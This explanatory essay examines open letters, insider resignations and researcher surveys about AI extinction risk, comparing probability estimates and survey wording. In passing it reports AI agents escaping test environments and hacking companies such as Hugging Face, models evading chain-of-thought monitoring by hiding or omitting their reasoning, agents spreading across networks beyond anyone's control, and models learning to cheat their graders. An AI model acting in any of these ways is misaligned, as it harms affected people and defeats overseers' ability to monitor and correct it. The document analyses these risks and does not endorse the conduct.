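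People find it as hard to agree on what a letter should request as on the reasons for it. Roose reported that few people at the leading AI laboratories had signed the pause letter, which asked those laboratories to stop part of their work. The extinction statement doesn't call on anyone in particular to act, so the chief executive of an AI laboratory could sign it and continue training models.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi identifies three choices of wording that made *Pacing the Frontier* easier to sign. The employees asked for preparations for a later slowdown, not an immediate one. They wrote of "pacing" development, where earlier campaigners had written of pausing or stopping it. They did not spell out the threat to human survival. Zvi would have preferred a stronger text, but thought many fewer people would have signed if it had said "stop".

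In comments that Zvi reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A week before the statement came out, an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and attacked another company. Soares suspected that readers would take the phrase to mean incidents of that kind, while some signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate. The ambiguity let people with very different fears sign the same statement, but a government official reading the statement would not know which risk to plan for.

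A small group of writers can also agree on reasons, because they can negotiate over every paragraph, as Bengio's group of 25 did. Thousands of signatories can only accept or reject a finished text. *Pacing the Frontier* partly gets around this by publishing personal comments from 76 signatories. The comments support the same request, but not all of them are about survival. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned that a race without assurances on safety and governance would not serve the public interest.

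### What moved the people who signed the pause letter

In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the pause letter's early signatories why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through in-person conversations and the rest through a questionnaire. The contributors included professors, retired academics and chief executives.

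Almost none of the signatories who contributed to Struckman and Kupiec's study had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause. A "large majority" did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count, but they write that "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk and that many were far more concerned with existing problems, including misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. The contributors agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

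Some signed despite serious disagreements with the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Vardi did not rule out doomsday, but wanted to deal first with "the clear and present danger". By contrast, the software researcher James Koppel worried most about existential risk and argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such AI. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), repeated Wiener's point that people may ask a machine for something other than what they really want.

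Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, and they acknowledge its small sample and bias. About three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute. Signatories who felt the press had misunderstood them may have been especially keen to reply, in which case the study understates how many feared extinction. Those who did fear extinction may also have been keen to reply, which would have the opposite effect. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories feared extinction, but it does establish that people signed for very different reasons.

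Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw the text only when FLI asked them to sign. The letter's reasons are therefore those of a small group, and most of the other signatures show only that the signatory found the text acceptable on balance.

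### Vagueness, present harms and the organizers' replies

Critics of the pause letter asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI replied that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. That would make the rule measurable, but the letter sets no such threshold, and the signatories had not agreed on one.

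Signatories of the 2025 statement disagreed about whether its 30 words called for a ban. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," Russell wrote in a comment quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are possible because the prohibition would end once certain conditions were met, and the statement does not specify who would decide that they had been. Russell's description fits better if scientists could meet the conditions within a few years, but if they never can, the prohibition is permanent.

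Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published the most detailed criticism of the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the day the statement came out. They thought that "risk from AI" suggested a machine acting on its own, although a person misusing AI could do the same damage much sooner. They pointed out that the company heads who signed were well placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and had proposed rules that would strengthen their position. They also argued that AI was already causing harm and increasing inequality, and that these problems should come first because people could act on them at once. They wrote that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers.

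The Center for AI Safety replied that society can work on both kinds of danger. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks listed misuse and misinformation among the immediate risks and said that governments and industry "need to also seriously confront" the possible threat to human existence. He noted that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19. A week later, the center added in its newsletter that different risks often have the same remedies. For example, if developers are legally liable for harm, they have a reason to prevent both copyright violations and chemical weapons. FLI likewise answered that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and listed laws and standards it had supported that address present harms.

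The argument about shared remedies works well for liability but doesn't apply to everything. A regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide how many will check hiring software for bias and how many will test new models for dangerous abilities. Lazar and his coauthors were right that "global priority" leaves such choices open.

Their argument about urgency depends on how far away the danger is. They believed that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In July 2026, however, more than a thousand employees signed a statement that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. That makes the danger harder to dismiss as remote, though present harms are no less serious. *Pacing the Frontier* also offers an answer to the challenge about data centers. A company head may sincerely fear the technology and still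 keep building it, because stopping alone would give competitors the lead. However, someone who simply wants to keep building could give the same explanation.

Other critics asked how extinction would happen. *Existential Risk?*, a reply published on the education site DeepLearning.AI a week after the extinction statement, has the subtitle "I Don't Get It!" and urges "a real conversation about the realistic risks". The organizers had chosen a format too short for a full argument, and the demand for one became a separate complaint in the philosophical literature.

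### What a signature can show

A signature shows that a named person was willing to support a text publicly, which was news in 2023. Tegmark recalled in an interview, reprinted in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, that many researchers and executives were anxious about existential risk but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongerers". He said the letter's key goal was to make them feel safe to speak. Hendrycks similarly told Roose that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The extinction statement's list of signatories refuted that belief without any argument.

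Open letters and joint statements work only if the signatures are genuine. The Future of Life Institute admitted that some people had maliciously added other people's names to the pause letter before its official release, and said it had since improved its checks. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

Even a genuine signature may not mean what readers assume. Schneier, a professional security analyst, signed the extinction statement. Two days after it came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had understood it to put AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He said he had focused on that comparison when he should have focused on the word "extinction". The statement was only 22 words long, so it is unsafe to assume that everyone who signed longer texts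 agreed with each line.

A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone could call reducing the risk a global priority whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, cites the statement to support the claim that many AI researchers think loss of control could be as severe as human extinction, but adds that opinions vary on how probable it is.

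Adding up the signatures on different letters would count some people several times. Bengio and Russell each signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, and both co-wrote the Science paper. Their repeated support is evidence that they hold the view firmly.

A list of signatures leaves out everyone who disagrees. *Pacing the Frontier* eventually had about 1,337 signatures, according to Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder who signed it himself (Clark, in *Import AI 467*). Early on, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with employee counts from LinkedIn (figures reprinted by Zvi). He found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4 percent of all these employees combined. The other 96 percent may include people who thought the statement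 was wrong, thought it too weak, worried about their careers or never saw it. To separate these groups, somebody would have to ask all of them the same question and count the answers on both sides.

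## Warnings by people who have built AI at the leading companies

People who resign from an AI company and publicly explain why choose their own words, unlike people who sign a statement someone else wrote. They may say what their colleagues believe, estimate the probability of disaster, and give a reason to expect it. Colleagues can confirm or dispute claims about their beliefs, and critics can examine the reason. The probability is harder to assess, especially if the speaker doesn't explain where it came from.

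### Departures from 2023 to early 2026

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without affecting the company, according to TechSpot. He told the New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He cited the speed of progress, saying to "look at how it was five years ago and how it is now" and project the difference forward. This supports a claim about how capable AI will become, but it doesn't explain why capable AI would harm anyone.

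Fortune reports that Hinton later compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless "very sure that it's not gonna want to kill you" when it grows up. Grown tigers are dangerous because their ancestors lived by hunting. An AI has no such ancestry, so the analogy needs a further argument that training can produce equally dangerous aims. Hinton also warned that companies might neglect safety to beat their competitors to market.

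Hinton has given similar probabilities for different events. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said in 2023 that there was about a 10 percent chance of AI having catastrophic consequences, and raised the figure a year later. Lichtenberg, however, dates the 10 to 20 percent range to 2023. In the tiger cub interview, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would "take over". By October 2026, 凤凰网 was reporting the same range for human extinction within a few decades. The chances of takeover and extinction should differ, unless Hinton thinks that a takeover would almost always kill everyone.

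In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left the company, as did Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling future AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to observe the company's priorities, but his statement was not a forecast of extinction.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, but mostly wrote about employees' freedom to speak about risks. They asked companies not to forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting them, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels failed. The letter is a reason not to assume that employees who stayed silent were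 unworried, since some may have feared the consequences of speaking.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". The warning drew about a million views, according to Lichtenberg, but little lasting attention.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

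In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives chose sensible phrasing for the press but expressed fear in private. He gave no probability of his own. His reasons for concern were that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire "real power and resources", and that companies might train a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind. He did not explain why AI would use its power to kill people, and his thread did not link to a longer text.

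Coxon qualified the claim about what AI developers believe. In his fourth post he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but felt locked in a race. The word "could" in the claim also leaves open how likely developers think that outcome is.

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at the two companies, but the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he had joined Anthropic only in July. If so, he could draw on only about two months of private conversations there. His account therefore needed confirmation from colleagues, and several gave it within a day.

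In his reply, Hubinger agreed that Anthropic's researchers hold this belief, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. As head of alignment science, he can know firsthand whether such a plan exists. The lack of one explains why he doesn't rule out disaster, but not why he chose 10 percent rather than 2 or 60. In 2019 he co-wrote a long paper on how training can produce a system with goals of its own, but his post didn't mention it.

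Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI, wrote the fullest reply. Marks set out five numbered points, though they are not the premises of a single argument. He reported that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. He gave no probability, but his reasons were more specific than Coxon's:

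- Developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, as they can with ordinary software.
- AIs from several companies had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real businesses, although nobody had asked them to.
- Existing methods nudge AIs toward better behavior but cannot reliably align them.
- As far as a plan exists, it is to build AIs that can align their successors better than people can align today's AIs.

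These points might fit together because, if people can't fully align the first AI in the series, it may pass its faults to the next. Marks did not spell this out or explain how the result would be everyone's death. He linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, which is shorter than his post, cites no works, and does not give a full argument either.

Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, replied that Coxon's account was "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reprints several more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but that people would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Alex Turner,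 who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been his job to work out how to prevent this.

On September 13 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei had written in an essay published on September 12 that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training".

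By then Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. The size of the audience is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. He also points to public anger over data centers, which had grown sharply that year and made people more ready to think badly of AI companies.

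The agreement among insiders may instead be what Zvi called a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once they see others do so. If so, the replies are evidence of what staff had thought for some time. Turner's reply fits this explanation, because if a company pays someone to prevent a disaster, someone there must already have thought of it.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

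Two days before Coxon's thread, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), a long essay on why AI development was becoming harder to control. He called alignment mainly a problem of generalization. A model learns how to behave in the situations that come up in training, and its developers have to hope that it will also behave well in other situations. As models become more capable, people use them in settings less and less like those in training.

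Pachocki described two ways of training a model to behave well and a weakness in each. Developers can reward it for following written principles, but how well this works depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. For example, the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers, against the spirit of their other training. Developers can also teach a model to act like the well-behaved characters in the text it first learned from. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

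Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, developers have to watch what their models do. OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company tries to reward only the results, not the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

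He concluded from this that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said the strongest counterargument was that people need much smarter AI quickly to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He accepted that need but did not think it excused recklessness.

The essay is the only one of that month's warnings described here that argues its case, but its conclusion is about the pace of development. Pachocki gave no probability and did not mention extinction. He worried that people might not remain in control of the future, which is closer to disempowerment. Readers have to trust him on some important points. He expects AI to start improving itself partly because of "internal results" that he doesn't describe, and outsiders can't easily check whether monitoring is getting worse because OpenAI hides the full chain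 of thought from its users.

In an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until nobody is in charge of them. Losing control of AI in this way would not by itself kill everyone.

### Estimates from Nanda, Turner and Christiano

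Later that September the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimony from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one video Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda and Hubinger both gave a minimum, so their answers are not two independent estimates of 10 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 60 percent could truthfully give the same answer.

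Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about why AI systems might seek power, told a summit in New Delhi on October 23 that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. In the Guardian in September, he had given about the same figure for an AI takeover without specifying a period. He called the October estimate an intuitive judgment based on his experience in AI safety. His reasons were that researchers may not foresee what emerges from very large training runs and may fail to keep the resulting systems aligned. He had left DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that, he wrote, did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so his departure isn't evidence for the estimate.

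Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback. After Coxon's thread, he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well and not for helping people, so they learn to cheat the people or programs that grade them. He did not give a percentage or predict extinction in either statement, although headlines grouped him with those who did.

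| Speaker | Report of what others believe | Own probability | Main reason given | Level of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI developers believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | None | Powerful systems that nobody understands; a race | Stated reasons |
| Hubinger | Confirms Coxon | Extinction: over 10% in ten years | No plan to align superintelligence | Stated reasons |
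| Marks | Confirms; senior staff worry more | None | AIs misbehave and nobody can reliably align them | Stated reasons |
| Benton | Confirms Coxon | None | None | Bare statement |
| Wang | The view is common among her peers | None | No viable scientific plan | Stated reasons |
| Wolfe | None | Says he doesn't know | The pace of development | Stated reasons |
| Pachocki | None | None | Poor generalization, weakening monitoring | Argued case, but not for extinction |
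| Nanda | None | Extinction: at least 10%, no period | None in the quoted remarks | Bare statement |
| Turner (October) | None | Extinction: one in three in ten years | Unforeseen results of large training runs | Stated reasons |
| Christiano (September) | None | "Meaningful risk" of losing control | None in the quoted remarks | Bare statement |
| Christiano (November) | None | "High risk" of a takeover in three years | Training rewards cheating | Stated reasons |

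### Whether the industry profits from the story

Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The science writer Philip Ball made a broader objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine Prospect. He argued that technology companies have long cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations other people can't comprehend. In his view, calling AI dangerous because it is the product of such genius flatters its makers and lets them set the terms of the debate. Journalists then assumed that the makers must know best, and hardly asked where the claims came from.

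Several insiders responded to the charge that such warnings are advertising. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Nobody can take him up on that offer, so it is weak evidence of sincerity, as Zeteo's editors hinted when they asked whether he would still make it after the company went public. Coxon left before he had earned any of his Anthropic shares, according to paddo, which is better evidence.

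The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that concerns about extinction go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though he allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate. Good had raised the possibility by 1959, when there was no AI industry to promote. Ball himself mentions Bostrom and Hawking, neither of whom had an AI product to sell. It is therefore hard to believe that the industry invented the story, though it may have profited from it.

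The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence about whether their warnings are sincere. The New York politician Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Those efforts count against the theory that the warnings are a bid for regulation that would keep out smaller rivals, but they also raise doubts about how seriously OpenAI takes the risks. Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement could deter investors, which suggests sincerity, but companies preparing to sell shares routinely list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

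The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts the warnings. He suspects that many people at these companies hold a kind of faith in technological salvation and sincerely expect to summon a "digital deity". He argues that they are wrong because nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence. His account explains the resignations and private fears as well as the insiders' account does, so the insiders' sincerity doesn't show that the danger is real. However, Newport's claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence has become harder to defend. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That isn't superintelligence, but it makes it risky to assume that the companies' methods will stop short of it.

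### What insiders can know

In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called Coxon's account a "plausible" firsthand view of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories, where Coxon could hear what his colleagues said in private. But Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon.

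The same distinction between firsthand observation and forecast applies to the other warnings. Hubinger can know that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Pachocki can see his company's monitoring results. The Jerusalem Post reported that Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found that the company's parts were becoming more isolated from each other and that it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology. Outsiders have good reason to take these claims seriously because the speakers saw what they describe. A forecast of extinction also draws on other subjects. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, agreed with Marcus that most of these insiders know little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe beginning.

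Insiders could answer that their warning doesn't depend on any particular weapon. If nobody can control a system far more intelligent than people, it may find a method that no specialist has considered. This is a serious reply, but it rests on reasoning rather than on what insiders have seen in their work.

The people who spoke out are also not a random sample of those who build AI. Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Turner all specialized in safety, a field that attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, and Palisade is an AI safety organization that was collecting testimony for the public. LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years, is also an insider, but he holds that stories of doom are themselves the harm, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Marks's claim that senior employees are more worried would be useful evidence if it held across the industry, but he offered it as an impression.

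The probabilities are the weakest part of the testimony, and Hinton has admitted this more readily than most. In the August 2026 CNN interview where he spoke of gut feeling, he also said that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", Scribner reports. The following month Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied in the Guardian in October that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. He said people would not get into a car if told it had a 10 percent chance of overturning.

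Hinton is right that a decision often doesn't require a precise number. If a 1 percent risk of extinction is enough to justify slowing down, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 10 or 20 percent. But passengers would ignore a risk of one in a billion, so the comparison works only if the figure is at least roughly right. Accident records and inspections can establish that for cars, but Hinton's gut feeling can't establish it for AI, so people who doubt his figure need to look at the reasons behind it.

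## Surveys of AI researchers

The employees who spoke out in September 2026 chose to do so, whereas a survey also counts researchers who think the danger is remote, if they reply. About half of those who answered gave at least a 5 percent (or 10 percent) chance when asked about human extinction from AI together with other disasters. Newspapers often report this as half of AI researchers seeing that chance of extinction alone, but most of the researchers who received the questions never replied, and those who did name other worries when they can choose their own.

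### Who asked whom, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 percent to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, but answers varied widely among the four groups surveyed. People who had attended conferences on AGI, who supplied 72 of the replies, gave an average of 24 percent. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI replied, and they gave an average of 8 percent.

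AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has since tried to survey active researchers. In 2016 it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and it did so again in 2022. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the last two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and compare them with the first. In all three rounds, AI Impacts asked a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to the outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 it has also asked about extinction directly.

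Other surveys of similar groups produced different figures. In a 2019 survey of conference authors that offered the same five outcomes, the median probability given to the worst was 2 percent, according to Grace and colleagues. In a 2022 survey, 36 percent of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL), covered more than 4,000 researchers. The UCL team suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate, and wanted to know whether most researchers agreed with those voices.

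AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote in its *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent AI researchers. The most quoted figures are therefore three years old, which is a long time in this field. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which an OpenAI model did less than three years later.

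Two more recent polls point to greater concern, but neither can replace the 2023 survey. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled the leaders and researchers who planned to attend. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them already worked on existential risk, so their answers show what the most worried part of the field thinks.

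*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on the other poll, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35 percent chose a slower pace, while 27 percent chose the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the questions were different. A researcher can also want a slowdown because of concerns about jobs or misinformation, without expecting human extinction.

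In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed AI researchers, asking only when they thought superintelligence would arrive. He used the results to argue that experts do not see AI as a threat.

| Survey | People invited | Replies (response rate) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Attendees of AI conferences, a Greek AI society, the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 (31%) | Divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI | Existential catastrophe: mean 18% (most-cited authors: 8%) |
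| Etzioni, 2016 | Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 80 (41%) | "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" | In more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | Divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)": median 5% |
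| Conference authors, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | Five long-run outcomes, as above | Extremely bad: median 2% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | Authors at conferences in the field | 327 (5%) | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | Agree: 36% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | Five outcomes, as above; probability that failure to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Extremely bad: median 5%, mean 14%; failure of control: median 10% (162 answers) |
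| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Five outcomes, as above; probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Extremely bad: median 5%, mean 9%; extinction or disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| UCL, first reported in 2025 | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 (4%) | "What worries you most about AI?" | Existential risk: 3.4% (3,718 answers) |
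| Summit attendees, 2026 | Leaders and researchers in existential risk and AI safety | 59 published | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

None of these surveys can confirm or refute Coxon's claim that AI developers think AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. AI Impacts asked about the next hundred years or set no date, and it combined extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive. Marks, another insider, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, but in the 2023 survey seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

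### A median of 5 percent and a mean of 16

For the extinction question that 1,321 people answered in 2023, one news report could truthfully give the researchers' estimate as 5 percent and another as 16 percent. The following eleven answers, which are invented, show how:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 70

The median is the sixth answer, 5 percent. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 178 ÷ 11, or about 16.2 percent. The two most worried people account for 120 of the 178 points. If each of them had said 25 percent, the mean would have been about 9.8 percent. If each had said 100, it would have been about 23.5 percent. The median would still have been 5 percent, because it doesn't depend on how far the highest answers are from the middle.

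The real answers are distributed in much the same way as those in the invented list. Kauk calculates that the middle 90 percent of real answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Grace and colleagues report that 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, compared with five out of eleven in the invented list.

The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean gives every answer equal weight, which makes sense if people with high estimates are as likely to be right as anyone else. But some people write 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea, and such answers raise the mean a good deal without indicating any particular fear. The spread is more informative than either figure, because answers range from 0 to 70 percent and researchers have not reached a shared estimate.

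Many AI researchers take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. It is therefore fair to say both that most AI researchers are optimistic and that most see a real chance of disaster.

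### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its extinction question. Half got the general version, about "future AI advances". A quarter estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to the same result. The remaining quarter got the general version with a hundred-year time limit.

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was 10 percent, twice the median for extinction from AI in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and misuse is another, so its probability can't be higher than the general one. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and many experiments have found that people often judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

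The doubling of the median, from 5 percent for AI in general to 10 percent for loss of control, exaggerates the difference between the answers. The share of people who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent for AI in general and 51 percent for loss of control, and two random groups of these sizes could differ by that much by chance. Most people answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as the share at 10 or above passes one half. With the hundred-year limit, the share was 41 percent and the median was 5. That share is lower, as it should be, because less can happen in a century than in all of time.

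There is a larger discrepancy with the five-outcome question, which nearly all respondents also answered. Their mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9 percent, against 16.2 percent for the general extinction question. If anything, one would expect the five-outcome figure to be higher, because respondents were told to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, and because "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. A likely explanation is that the five answers had to add up to 100, so respondents had to consider good outcomes too, which the extinction question didn't require.

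The researchers' average estimate can change by nearly half depending on the wording of the question. The median varies less. It was 5 or 10 percent for every wording AI Impacts tried in 2022 and 2023, though it was 2 percent in the 2019 survey.

The forecast dates depend far more on the wording of the question than the risk estimates do. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of this happening by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

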